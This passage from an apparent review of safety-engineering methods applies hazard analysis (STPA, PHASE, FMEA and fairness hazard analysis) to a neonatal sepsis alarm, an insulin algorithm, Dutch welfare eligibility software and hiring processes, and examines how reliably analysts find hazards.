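Neither list includes unequal treatment, even though unequal dosing was a reason for starting the insulin project. One scenario in the supplement does describe a sepsis model that treats some groups of infants unfairly. It links this to "equity (L5)", but L5 in the list is quality.

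A system boundary marks the part of a system that an analysis covers. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries in each case. For the sepsis alarm, they cover data preparation, building and testing the model, and doctors' use of it. For the insulin algorithm, they cover the algorithm's design, its operation inside the device, and the use of the device in patient care.

They chose these boundaries because each contains someone or something that can make decisions. Developers choose the data, the type of model and the tests, but they don't directly choose what the model learns and sometimes can't tell what it has learned. A boundary around the model alone would therefore leave out the people who can correct it.

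One hazard in data preparation is that the training data might include measurements that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if the records show who had an extra blood test, the model may learn that an extra test predicts sepsis. It would score well on old records, but on the ward it would sound the alarm after the doctor had acted. Van den Berg and colleagues took care to exclude such variables, so this control was already in place.

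Analysts can also miss harms because of where they draw the system boundary. Within the insulin device, the analysts found 17 unsafe control actions, nearly all of them leading to too much or too little insulin, and reported that none related directly to social or ethical risk. That is hard to reconcile with their own tables, which link both hazards to loss of quality of life, the loss they classed as social. Their diagram also has no direct line from the patient to the algorithm or the pump, so a patient about to go for a run, which can lower blood sugar, has no way to signal this to the algorithm. A button to announce exercise or pause the pump would restore some of the patient's autonomy.

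Analysis with the wider boundaries identified social causes that an analyst with time to study only the device would have missed. Developers might train the algorithm on simulated patients who do not represent some populations, and doctors might avoid prescribing the device to people who would benefit.

### When advice becomes control

Depending on hospital policy, the sepsis alarm can be either feedback or a control action.

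If doctors are free to ignore the alarm, it is feedback because it only informs them. In that case, the doctor is at the top of the diagram and has two control actions: ordering a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, and diagnosing and treating the infant. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the alarm, the alarm moves above the doctor and becomes a third control action. A wrong alarm then has a different path to harm, even though the software is the same.

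Suppose the alarm sounds for a healthy baby whose heart rate has dipped. Under the optional policy, the doctor examines the baby, finds nothing wrong and does nothing further. The false alarm would harm the baby only if the doctor also made a mistake. If every alarm requires a blood culture, the doctor's judgement no longer protects the baby, because blood is taken even if the doctor is sure the baby is well.

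The number of false alarms then matters much more. *Continuous prediction and clinical alarm management of late-onset sepsis in preterm infants* (2024) describes another model, which detected 71.6% of cases and raised 1.15 alarms per patient per day. Only 9.9% of the alarms were correct. If every alarm required a blood culture, the average infant would have blood taken about eight times a week, about seven of them unnecessarily. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the number of unnecessary cultures, but the model would miss more infections.

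The risk of missing an infection also depends on the policy. When the alarm is optional, a doctor may wrongly take silence as a sign that the baby is well. A mandatory alarm need not increase this risk, as long as doctors may still order tests without one. If the hospital also refused tests when there was no alarm, perhaps to save money, it would delay treatment for many infants. In the Dutch simulation, up to 53% of cases had no alarm before doctors suspected an infection.

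So the two policies call for different controls, such as these illustrations:

| Design question | Doctors may ignore the alarm | Doctors must act on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | Where staff still pay attention to alarms | Where the infections caught early outweigh the harm of needless tests and antibiotics |
| What to do about false alarms | Show the readings behind the alarm so that the doctor can judge it | Let a senior doctor cancel the test and record the reason |
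| What to do about missed infections | Train staff not to treat silence as an all-clear | Guarantee that doctors can order tests without an alarm |
| Who checks the results | The ward reviews how doctors respond to alarms | The hospital reviews the rule itself, including the harm from tests it required |

The Dutch study's limit of three alarms a day belongs in the middle column. Van den Berg and colleagues chose it to avoid alarm fatigue, where staff hear so many alarms that they stop responding. A hospital that made the alarm mandatory would have to choose the limit again, based on what the infants can tolerate.

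The supplement has both diagrams, but its 12 unsafe control actions for clinical use include failures of the alarm as a controller, so they fit the diagram for the mandatory policy. Under the optional policy, the same failures would be loss scenarios in which bad feedback leads a doctor to make a wrong decision.

A hospital can also turn advice into control without a formal rule. Most doctors will order the test if they have to justify every ignored alarm to a committee, or fear that a lawyer will ask about it. The opioid score has a similar effect when doctors are free to disregard it but worry about an investigation. Analysts should therefore ask what happens to a person who ignores the advice, and redraw the diagram if the answer changes.

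### Malfunctions, bad decisions and poor coordination

Rismani and colleagues sort the unsafe control actions from their cases into three types:

- Malfunction: the insulin pump does not release the necessary dose, or the sepsis alarm is wrong.
- Poor design or misuse: the developers select variables that reveal a doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis.
- Failed coordination: the developers receive wrong or late safety requirements, as with the image generator.

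The types are a useful reminder to look beyond broken parts, but wrong alarms do not fit well under malfunction. A model that ranks infants correctly 73% of the time will raise false alarms even when it works as its developers built it. An engineer may look for a fault to repair and find none, when the remedy is to change the threshold or the hospital's policy.

Insulin dosing has a similar problem. Insulin works for hours, so a patient's blood sugar may still be high an hour after a dose that will eventually be enough. An algorithm that looks only at the current reading could give a second dose, and the two together could push the blood sugar dangerously low even though the sensor, pump and program all worked.

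Many reinforcement learning algorithms can make this error because they assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision. Basu and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when earlier doses are still acting. They propose a pharmacology-based method that lets existing algorithms account for these lasting effects, along with a new reward function. In STPA terms, this corrects the algorithm's process model, which left out the insulin already in the body.

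### Systems that change after release

An analysis can also become outdated, because a learned system may begin to give different instructions over time, and some generative models acquire abilities that amount to new control actions missing from the diagram. Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to allow for this when they look for unsafe control actions.

An insulin-dosing algorithm that keeps learning from its user could change after release in ways that earlier tests did not cover. For example, it might learn to give small doses to a patient who trains for a marathon all summer. If she then broke an ankle in autumn and stopped moving, the doses would be too small until the algorithm relearned her needs. The manufacturer could limit how much the doses can change in a week and alert her doctor when the change reaches that limit.

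The published analysis lists seven loss scenarios for the device, including a badly designed reward, a faulty sensor and damaged tubing. None involves an algorithm that has changed since its release, which is surprising because the authors use the insulin case to illustrate adaptive systems.

A model can become unsafe without changing if the conditions in which it is used change. The sepsis model was trained on data from hospital stays between 2008 and 2019. If the ward has since changed how it supports babies' breathing, the same oxygen reading may mean something different. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) argue in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* that a safety case that was adequate at design time may fall short in operation, often because people interact with the system in ways its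 designers did not assume. They therefore want assessment to continue throughout a system's life.

### The PHASE guideline

Rismani and colleagues turned their experience into Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a guideline for people without training in safety engineering. It keeps the four steps of STPA and adds advice for machine learning. Analysts use published lists of social harms to look for losses of all three kinds, and usually identify four to six. They choose a boundary based on what the designers control, what information is available and what regulation requires. They then name two to six hazards and begin with a small diagram of about four or five control actions. They update the analysis whenever the control structure changes.

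The worked example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The example's four losses are the developer's reputation, justice, the judge's credibility and privacy. It does not list the defendant's liberty separately, although a wrong score could cost someone years in prison. The instructions for unsafe control actions are also confusing in one place, because they put an incorrect control action under "providing" in the definitions but under "not providing" in the questions for analysts.

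PHASE has no step for writing safety requirements, so a team that follows it finishes with a list of causes and still has to decide what to change. *RL-STPA* (2026), a later adaptation of STPA for reinforcement learning, includes safety requirements as a fifth step.

Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE helps analysts find hazards that arise from the whole system, take social causes into account, trace each harm to whoever can prevent it, and watch for new hazards as the system changes. The two sepsis diagrams support the claim about tracing harm, since they show when responsibility moves from the doctor to the hospital. The insulin device results make the evidence on social causes mixed. The claim about new hazards has the least support, because neither medical system was in use yet and the team could not observe changes after release.

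A more basic problem is that the evidence rests on the team's own reflections on what the method had allowed them to do. The lead author carried out or led the analyses, and her co-authors commented on them. The team used the original STPA handbook and wrote PHASE afterwards, so the cases cannot show that PHASE works better than ordinary STPA. Neither medical case compares the method with any other. The team also warns that the results depend on the analysts' values, and that describing relationships as control and feedback misses some of the ways people collaborate and influence one another.

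The team also tried a draft with four graduate students in a course on responsible AI and presented the guideline at workshops. They write that the pilot helped them validate and improve it, but they report no figures on how many hazards the students found, how long they took or whether they agreed with one another. Comments from four students can make a guideline easier to read. To test whether it helps people notice more harms, the researchers could have several teams analyze the same system, half using PHASE and half using the original handbook, and compare their results with harms the system's users had already reported.

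## Welfare eligibility software in a Dutch city

Dutch municipalities pay social assistance to residents who cannot find work and no longer qualify for unemployment insurance. In one city, a program called Avola compares each applicant's details with the legal conditions and advises a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) ran an STPA on this arrangement in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, without naming the city. Unlike the opioid and face recognition teams, they brought in people whose job is to challenge such systems.

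Avola is a rule engine, not a machine learning system. A contractor turns the law into written rules, legal experts check them, and the program applies them to the applicant's data without learning from past decisions.

Some of its hazards carry over to learned models all the same. Rotterdam used a learned model until 2021 to choose which benefit recipients to re-examine for fraud (Amsterdam later tried one too). Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, applied STPA to the Rotterdam system and found five hazards. Here is how each might look in a rule engine:

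| Hazard in Rotterdam's learned model | In a rule engine like Avola |
|---|---|
| Biased training data and unsuitable features | No training data, but an applicant's records can be out of date |
| Staff cannot follow a model with 315 features | Staff can read the rules, but may trust them too much |
| Recipients do not learn that a model selected them | Much the same |
| Complaints come late or not at all | Much the same |
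| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have cleared | A wrong rule refuses the same person each time she applies |

Buszydlik and colleagues concluded that, even on optimistic assumptions, better explanations of the model could reduce only two of the five hazards. Avola's rules are readable and most of the problems remain, which supports their conclusion.

One large advantage of written rules is that someone can compare them with the law, while a learned system may have nothing to compare. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) followed a public-sector machine learning project for 15 months and found that the project's requirements existed only in people's heads or habits.

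### Eight participants and six maps

Eight people took part in the Avola study. Four worked for the municipality, two for municipal ombudsmen (who mediate between residents and the city), and two for civil society organisations that campaign on digital rights and open government. None of the participants were caseworkers, software developers or benefit claimants.

Only six of the eight participants drew maps. The product owner, who manages Avola's development for the city, gave an interview but did not attend a workshop. City staff met in one three-hour workshop and the outsiders in another. Each person at the workshops received a large printed map of the system, based mainly on the city's public algorithm register, and a worksheet with 11 questions, such as what was missing. They worked alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes for another 40. The researchers merged the six maps and did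 the rest of the STPA themselves.

City staff mostly added the political chain of command. Civil society staff added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked which version of Avola the city's risk assessments covered. Ombudsman staff added the least. One of them said that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

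The resulting control structure runs roughly like this, from the top down:

- Parliament and the interior ministry are above the city council.
- The council oversees the aldermen, who commission Avola and approve it before use, relying on the risk assessments. (The paper calls the aldermen legislators, but in Dutch cities they form the executive board with the mayor.)
- The product owner manages the contractor, which maintains the rules and receives incident reports.
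- Avola advises the caseworkers, and quality assurance staff check whether a caseworker who departs from the advice had good reason.
- Applicants can complain to the city, then turn to the ombudsman or a court.

As with the sepsis alarm, the quality check could make Avola's advice hard to refuse, because caseworkers have to write a justification only when they disagree with the advice.

### What the register left out

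The published table has three losses. For each, the city's register described a safeguard but left out what a reader would need to judge it:

| Loss | How it could happen | Shown on the register | Missing from the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of benefits | Official records are out of date, Avola advises refusal, and the caseworker trusts it | A caseworker makes the final decision | Whether caseworkers have the time and freedom to disagree |
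| Declining performance | Staff settle complaints one by one, so nobody notices that a rule is wrong | A complaints procedure exists | Whether anyone looks for patterns in complaints |
| No workable way to contest a decision | An ombudsman asks how the city tested the rules, and the documents do not explain it | The city carried out two impact assessments | What they found, who took part and when |

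Declining performance would fit better as a hazard, because it does harm only by causing wrong decisions. The table also omits payments to people who are not entitled to them, even though having to repay a year of benefits may put a family in serious trouble.

De Troya and colleagues argue that the register alone would not have revealed these scenarios. That seems right, but the workshops were only partly responsible for revealing them. The most damaging evidence came from the city's internal assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, which the municipality let the researchers read. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers' interview questions also quote the assessment as describing tools for monitoring and accountability as "missing or still under development". An analyst who read the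 assessment without holding workshops might have found much of the same, but the researchers did not test this.

The childcare benefits scandal shows the harm such a system can do when nobody outside can examine it. The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed many into poverty or deeper into it. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, analysed the scandal with STPA. Several divisions recorded suspicions in one database by different standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had entered or changed a warning. People on a monitoring list received extra checks and stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. Until 2019, data from the list also trained the models that flagged people for checks. Debt collectors misread a mark meaning "assess further" as proof of fraud and refused the marked families a personal payment plan.

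Registers are meant to make such systems easier to scrutinise, but their entries can be too reassuring. The Leiden region also uses Avola, and its entry in the Algorithm Register, *Assess assistance application*, contains the sentence "Incorrect information is the only possibility of wrong advice from AVOLA". But the entry also describes the software as an interpretation of the law, and that interpretation could be wrong even when the information is correct. As of April 2024, the impact assessment field was blank in *Social Domain*, the register's entry for a similar tool used by around 80 municipalities.

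Residents can request the missing documents under the Open Government Act, but the response may come too late for a refused applicant who has rent to pay. When Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, asked the ten largest municipalities for their impact assessments, eight missed the legal deadline.

Algorithm registers may do more good inside the organisations that fill them in than for the public. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, calls them a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because they can discipline an organisation even if they don't inform the public. The Netherlands is also more open than most countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists it among three notable examples, while many governments regulate AI transparency without disclosing their own systems.

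### Controls against a wrongful refusal

Suppose a woman applies for assistance after her partner moves out. The population register still has him at her address, so Avola counts his wages and advises refusal. The hazard is that an eligible household goes without money because of a wrong decision that nobody corrects. The paper has no list of controls, but its unsafe control actions lead to some fairly directly. These are illustrations:

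| What goes wrong | Safety requirement | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker accepts wrong advice | Nobody may lose benefits over a record they had no chance to correct | Before refusing, the city sends the applicant the deciding data and allows a week for corrections |
| The complaint goes back to the caseworker who handled the case | Someone else must reconsider the decision | A second caseworker hears the appeal, and the city pays an advance in the meantime |
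| Nobody asks the contractor to correct a faulty rule | The people who maintain the rules must hear about every error | Each complaint record names the rule involved, and the contractor gets a monthly count |
| A faulty rule stays in use | No refusal may depend on a rule under investigation | A named official can suspend a rule, or all of Avola, the same day |

The monthly count matters because caseworkers can learn little from a single complaint. For example, a faulty rule might wrongly refuse 40 households a year, of which one in ten complains. If the four complaints are randomly assigned among 20 caseworkers, there is a 73% chance that no caseworker sees more than one (19/20 × 18/20 × 17/20), in which case each would look like an isolated mistake. In a count by rule, all four would appear on the same line. The contractor could then correct the rule and rerun the year's applications, which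 would also identify the 36 households that never complained.

This would be harder with a learned model. If staff couldn't trace a complaint to a specific faulty rule, they would have to group complaints by the applicants' circumstances. Retraining the model to fix one group's results could also change other groups' results.

The named official needs the power to stop the system. Rotterdam's city government has made one alderman responsible for governing algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025), but an alderman is unlikely to notice a faulty rule in daily use. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues interviewed 12 Dutch professionals who build, manage or supervise such systems. One said that whoever is responsible should have the chance to prevent accidents. Another warned that when several people share responsibility,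 each may assume "it will probably be all right".

Stopping Avola is safe only if caseworkers can still assess claims without it. One professional feared that organisations would replace skilled staff with cheaper workers who merely check the computer. The city could have caseworkers assess a sample of applications by hand every month, before they see Avola's advice. That would keep them in practice and give the city the error rate it lacks.

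### Who decides what counts as a loss

All these controls depend on the list of losses. The comparison with aviation is weakest here because people agree that a plane crash is a loss but disagree about many welfare outcomes.

For example, suppose a claimant's mother buys her groceries every week, and the rules count such gifts as income. Avola correctly advises a lower payment, and the claimant can no longer pay her rent. One councillor sees no loss because the city applied the law, while another counts the unpaid rent as a loss. The Avola analysis in effect follows the first view, because its loss of benefits covers only people who are legally eligible. Analysts cannot use STPA to decide which view is right, but the hazards and controls they identify depend on which one they adopt.

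Aviation safety engineers agree on which losses to prevent partly because they leave out matters that people dispute, such as aircraft noise, emissions and ticket prices. They can prevent crashes without settling those disputes. Most of the losses from welfare software are disputed, so an analyst who left them out would have little to analyse.

The interviews by Delfos and colleagues suggest that even professionals in the same field think first of different losses. Discriminatory decisions came up as an accident in five of the 11 interviews, and privacy breaches in four others. The questions were open, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it, but the two groups might well have begun an STPA with different lists of losses.

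Delfos and colleagues also report, as a gap in current practice, that the interviewees did not discuss explicit safety goals, meaning clear statements of which accidents a system must prevent. Their study design makes such gaps easy to find, because they counted whatever the interviewees mentioned as support for systems theory and whatever the interviewees left out as an oversight. But missing goals are still a problem here, because people who never write down which losses they want to prevent may not notice that they disagree.

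One reply to the objection is to let more people take part. The Avola study is a poor test of this, because the participants worked only on the map and the researchers drew up the list of losses. The researchers chose ombudsmen and campaigners because they already act on citizens' behalf and have the expertise to press a case. But ombudsmen mostly hear from people who complain, and Buszydlik and colleagues note that recipients may be reluctant to complain because they depend on the money. If a woman was refused and moved in with her sister without complaining, neither the ombudsman's files nor the city's would record the move. Interviews with people chosen at random from last year's refusals could reach her. They would probably make the list of losses better and longer, but not settle which losses matter most.

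Another reply is to keep separate lists and see which controls serve all of them. Jatho and colleagues had separate lists for society and individuals in their face recognition study. For Avola, the lists might belong to claimants, the city's treasurer and a privacy group:

| Possible control | Claimants (wrongful refusals) | Treasurer (wrongful payments) | Privacy group (intrusive checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
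| Caseworkers assess a sample by hand | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| The city accepts an applicant's own statement when records are old | Helps | Hurts | Helps |
| Avola checks more databases | Helps if the data are current | Helps | Hurts |

This works better than you would expect from the objection. The three groups can adopt the sample without agreeing on anything else. Much of the Avola case is similar, because hardly anyone benefits from a faulty rule that nobody corrects. Separate lists don't help with the other two rows, where someone has to lose.

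Elected politicians have a better claim to decide those rows than a contractor or a research team. In April 2025 Rotterdam prepared a proposal for its council on the political values that should guide algorithms, including a section on weighing them against each other (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025). General values will not settle much, because most councillors can vote for both fairness and efficiency. They need a specific choice, such as whether to spare 30 eligible households a refusal if that means making ten wrongful payments. An STPA can show where that choice arises, but the figures have to come from error records, which Avola's city did not keep.

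A council can also outvote the people who bear the loss. Only 6.1% of Rotterdam's residents receive social assistance, though Buszydlik and colleagues report that this is the highest share in the country. Courts provide some protection. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. Such losses have to stay on the list even when a majority would remove them.

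## Recruitment at two organisations

People who agree on what counts as a loss may still identify different ways for it to happen. Most analyses of social harm cannot show how much this matters, because one person or team produced a single list of hazards. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) examines hiring at two organisations. Two analysts worked separately before comparing notes, and their counts show how far their lists agreed.

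One organisation is a European manufacturer of industrial machinery with about 2,000 staff. The other is a school of a public university in Switzerland, which opened in 2025 and has about 150 staff. The company's director responsible for human resources described its hiring process to the researchers, and two human resources specialists described the university's. No job applicants took part.

### Fairness hazard analysis in four steps

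The method adapts Preliminary Hazard Analysis, which engineers use early on, before a detailed design exists. A fairness hazard is a condition in a process that can lead to unfair treatment. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the system. The analysts draw the process as a diagram of activities, decisions, people and software.
2. Identify the hazards. They go through the diagram and ask how each step could treat someone unfairly.
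3. Assess the hazards. They describe the consequences of each one, find the first later decision it would affect, and rate its impact and likelihood.
4. Plan the controls. They propose at least one change to the process for each hazard.

The first decision a problem affects matters because it is the organisation's last chance to correct the problem before it spreads. For example, if a reviewer marks down a CV from an unfamiliar university, the first decision affected is whom to interview. A second reader could catch the mistake before the interviews, but nobody is likely to look at that CV again afterwards.

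Impact runs from low (minor unfairness to a few people) through moderate and high to critical (structural unfairness that may break the law). Likelihood runs from rare to systemic, which means that the hazard is built into the rules and will recur until someone changes them. The analysts look up the risk in a table. An impact of "none" always means no risk, and the other combinations are:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
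|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

Looking up the combination avoids the multiplication that makes the risk priority number misleading. However, the "none" rating covers differences in treatment that are intentional and justified, which is a judgement about legitimacy rather than impact. A requirement for fluent German has a large effect on the many applicants it excludes, even if the job needs it. If the job doesn't need it, an organisation that rates the impact as "none" has excused itself from fixing anything. The method does at least make analysts write such cases down, so that someone else can object.

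The ratings had little influence in this study because the researchers proposed controls for every hazard. They did not test whether the ratings were reliable.

### The small part played by AI

At both organisations, people read the applications, hold the interviews and choose whom to hire. Generative AI helps write recruitment material such as job descriptions, and at the university it also helps with interview questions. Only one of the company's 15 hazards and three of the university's 14 involve AI. The group first tried the method in *Fairness as a first-class requirement* (2026), on an invented hiring process that gave AI a much larger role, with software that ranked the candidates.

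One of the university's AI hazards is that a candidate who practises with the same language model that the university uses to write its questions may find the real interview familiar. The researchers suggest using several models and changing the questions regularly.

### From hazard to control

The company's interviews had no fixed structure. One applicant for a job as a service engineer might spend the interview describing a machine she once repaired, while another might talk about his hobbies. The interviewers would have no common basis for comparing the two, and may choose the one they liked more. The proposed control is to use the same questions and criteria for every candidate for the post, with a few follow-up questions specific to the location.

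A second interview assesses "attitude", which is even more open to personal taste. The researchers propose a scoring rubric that lists the behaviour interviewers should look for. Interviewers would have to support each score with evidence from the interview, so a comment such as "not a team player" would no longer be enough.

Neither control helps someone who never applied because the advertisement put them off. For that hazard, a member of the human resources staff who is not involved in the hire would check the job description for unnecessary requirements. The table gives the staff's reactions to this and some other proposals:

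| Hazard | Proposed control | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Company: a job description discourages qualified people | An independent reviewer checks it | Feasible |
| Company: reviewers favour candidates with familiar backgrounds | A rubric for scoring CVs | Feasible |
| Company: the layout of a CV sways the reviewer | A standard application form | Hazard accepted, control rejected |
| University: senior or dominant members sway a committee | Members record their own assessments before the discussion, and a moderator leads it | Early assessments welcomed |
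| University: nobody is responsible for checking that each step is done properly | Someone audits past cases | Hazard rejected as worded |

The company's director called the CV hazard "super realistic" but would not adopt the form. She said the firm took a personal approach to applicants and that a form would amount to "policing in the first encounter". Broccia and colleagues point out that a rubric for reviewers, or software that extracts comparable facts from each CV, could serve the same purpose. The rubric seems the better choice because extraction software may misread an unusual career, creating a new hazard.

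The university's staff corrected the analysis more often. Several of the proposed safeguards, such as multiple reviewers and breaks between interviews, already existed there at least in part. The staff also rejected the claim that nobody oversees the process, because a named person is in charge and can withhold approval. However, the reply quoted in the paper concerns professorships, and the university can appoint student assistants without the standard procedure.

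The objections were mostly practical. The director worried about cost and the burden on candidates. The university's staff said that large committees were difficult to schedule and specialised recruitment networks difficult to reach. They also doubted that detailed criteria could standardise judgements that are partly qualitative.

Broccia and colleagues link the university's corrections to its formal rules and existing safeguards, but the length of the meetings may also have mattered. The director had 30 minutes for 15 hazards and their controls, about two minutes for each pair, while the university's staff had two hours for 14. The director's view that the list had no important gaps is therefore weak evidence that it was complete.

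The researchers proposed controls but did not implement any or measure an effect on hiring, and the university's safeguards were in place before the study began. Most of the proposals are procedures, which busy people can skip. The university could strengthen one of them by having its existing recruitment platform withhold the committee's ranking form until every member has submitted a written assessment.

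### How many hazards the analysts missed

Both analysts marked hazards by hand on a printed copy of the same diagram. They then compared their findings and, after discussion, kept every hazard that only one of them had found.

| | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on the shorter list | 9 | 9 |
| Hazards on the longer list | 13 | 11 |
| On both lists | 7 | 6 |
| Found in total | 15 | 14 |
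| Estimated to exist | 16.7 | 16.5 |

The two analysts had fewer than half of their hazards in common in each case. This concerns repeatability, which *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines as whether different analysts reach the same results with the same method on the same system. The paper notes that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, which changes the rest of the analysis. The hiring analysts avoided this problem because they shared a diagram, and they would probably have agreed less if each had drawn their own.

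The last row of the table is not from Broccia and colleagues, but their counts are enough to calculate it. It uses capture-recapture, a technique that biologists developed to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, tag them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied the same reasoning to two lists of hazards:

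N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of hazards on both, and N is the estimated total. At the company, the analyst with the shorter list found 7 of the 13 hazards on the longer one, or 54%. If the 9 hazards on the shorter list are also 54% of all the hazards, the total is 9 × 13 / 7, or about 17. The university's figures give 9 × 11 / 6, also about 17. By this estimate, the two analysts together missed only two or three hazards at each organisation.

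That is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that the analysts worked independently, that all hazards were equally easy to find, and that everyone matched the entries correctly and listed only real hazards. The second assumption is the least plausible. Suppose the company's process contains 31 hazards. Six are obvious enough for any analyst to find, and each analyst finds one in five of the other 25. On average, each would list 11 hazards (6 + 5). They would share the six obvious ones and one of the others, and list 15 in total. The formula would then give 11 × 11 / 7, or about 17. These figures are almost the same as the real ones, yet the analysts would have missed 16 of the 31 hazards.

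The analysts were also not fully independent. Both knew the method well, and neither could easily find a hazard in something the diagram left out. The university's staff pointed to such a gap in the informal and exceptional cases that make up the "messy world around these processes". *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) also reports that estimates of this kind fell well short of the real number of defects when there were fewer than four inspectors.

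The estimate may instead be too high if some entries are not real hazards, as the university's staff argued about oversight. This seems a smaller problem, since the staff accepted most of the list.

### Agreement in other industries

Caseley and colleagues tested whether separate teams identify the same hazards by comparing two firms that were competing to supply the same equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Halfway through the assessment, the firms had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common. Teams may therefore converge as they learn more about a system. But a different auditor matched the lists the second time, and matching them takes some judgement. For example, one firm wrote "human error" where the other had three separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals.

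The estimated total also fell from 68 to 47 between the two comparisons, which shows how unstable such estimates are. At the end, the firms still agreed on the severity of only 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one firm's rating was negligible and the other's was catastrophic. Some of the disagreements came from differences in design, since one firm used more toxic materials.

A hospital study found less agreement and could also compare the lists with real events. Two teams in the same English hospital trust separately ran an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) reports that each team listed about 50 failures, that only 17 were on both lists, and that the teams did not agree on the five most serious. One team made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with nine in common, so most of the recommended changes depended on which team did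 the analysis.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, checked the lists against 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%. Capture-recapture gives a similar figure. It estimates a total of about 147 failures (50 × 50 / 17), of which the teams had found 83, or 56%. With so few incidents, the two percentages may be close by chance. The failures the teams missed are more worrying, because seven of the nine incidents they had not foreseen were omitted doses, the most common type in the records.

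An employer could check a list of hiring hazards against complaints in the same way. The check would be weaker because rejected applicants rarely learn how the reviewers treated other applicants.

Larger teams of specialists seem to agree on the gravest dangers. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven teams that analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Their accident scenarios differed a great deal in detail, but every team found the most important events. Their numerical estimates differed much more, ranging from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years for the rupture of one pipe. The teams that calculated frequencies still largely agreed on which events were most and least likely, so a rough ranking may be reliable even when the frequencies are not.

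Some disagreement reflects real differences between workplaces. Two institutions that gave the same kind of radiotherapy shared only six of their top 20 failures, which *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* attributes mainly to operational details. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) compared analysts' results with the same analysts' earlier results, and found only weak to moderate reliability for STPA and two other methods. Differences between workplaces cannot explain that inconsistency.

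### Getting a more complete list

The simplest way to miss fewer hazards is to have several people work alone first and then combine their lists. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that, in a test of one of the other two methods, individual analysts did poorly compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. At the company, the analyst with the shorter list, working alone, would have missed six of the 15 known hazards. The image generator study relied on one lead researcher, so it may well have missed some hazards too.

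Working alone matters because a colleague who has read the first list is likely to think along the same lines. Discussion is more useful for scoring. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that members of the same team scored failures very differently, and they favour scoring by consensus because it reveals the reasons for those differences.

A third analyst with the same background would probably add less than someone who knows the process from another side, such as a recently rejected applicant or the assistant who schedules the interviews. Broccia and colleagues also recommend asking about exceptions and informal practices before drawing the diagram. A language model can produce a far longer list in minutes, but that list may still miss something as ordinary as an omitted dose.

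## A trail-recommending chatbot analysed with a language model

A list written by a language model appeals to software companies because few have the time or training to write one by hand. Two interview studies from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, recorded the obstacles.

### Why companies seldom looked for hazards

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assessed, managed or researched the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Their employers rewarded research teams for papers and product teams for launches, so looking for risks seemed like a delay. One research scientist expected a product team to reply that the work "doesn't align with how I'm being measured". Time was also short, and a research manager described having one month to build a dataset for testing how a product could go wrong. Teams rarely included people with the right expertise, so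 someone had to find them, bring them in and explain the product before they could help.

The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, STPA and FMEA, and another ten discussing it with the practitioners, none of whom was a safety engineer. They liked the structure but expected trouble fitting the methods into fast-moving projects. These were first impressions, as they had not tried either method.

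Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. Formal hazard analysis was mostly limited to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, and only one interviewee described a formal process that the company tracked. One company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it, so the team used spreadsheets. Another liked a new method that an interviewee had developed, but found it too complicated for its schedule. Some organisations avoided looking for hazards because they feared being blamed for what they found. One organisation instead paid a bonus to any employee who had reported a potential failure that later occurred.

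A faster analysis would help with the lack of time and partly with the lack of expertise, but it would not change what a company rewards.

### STPA at Google

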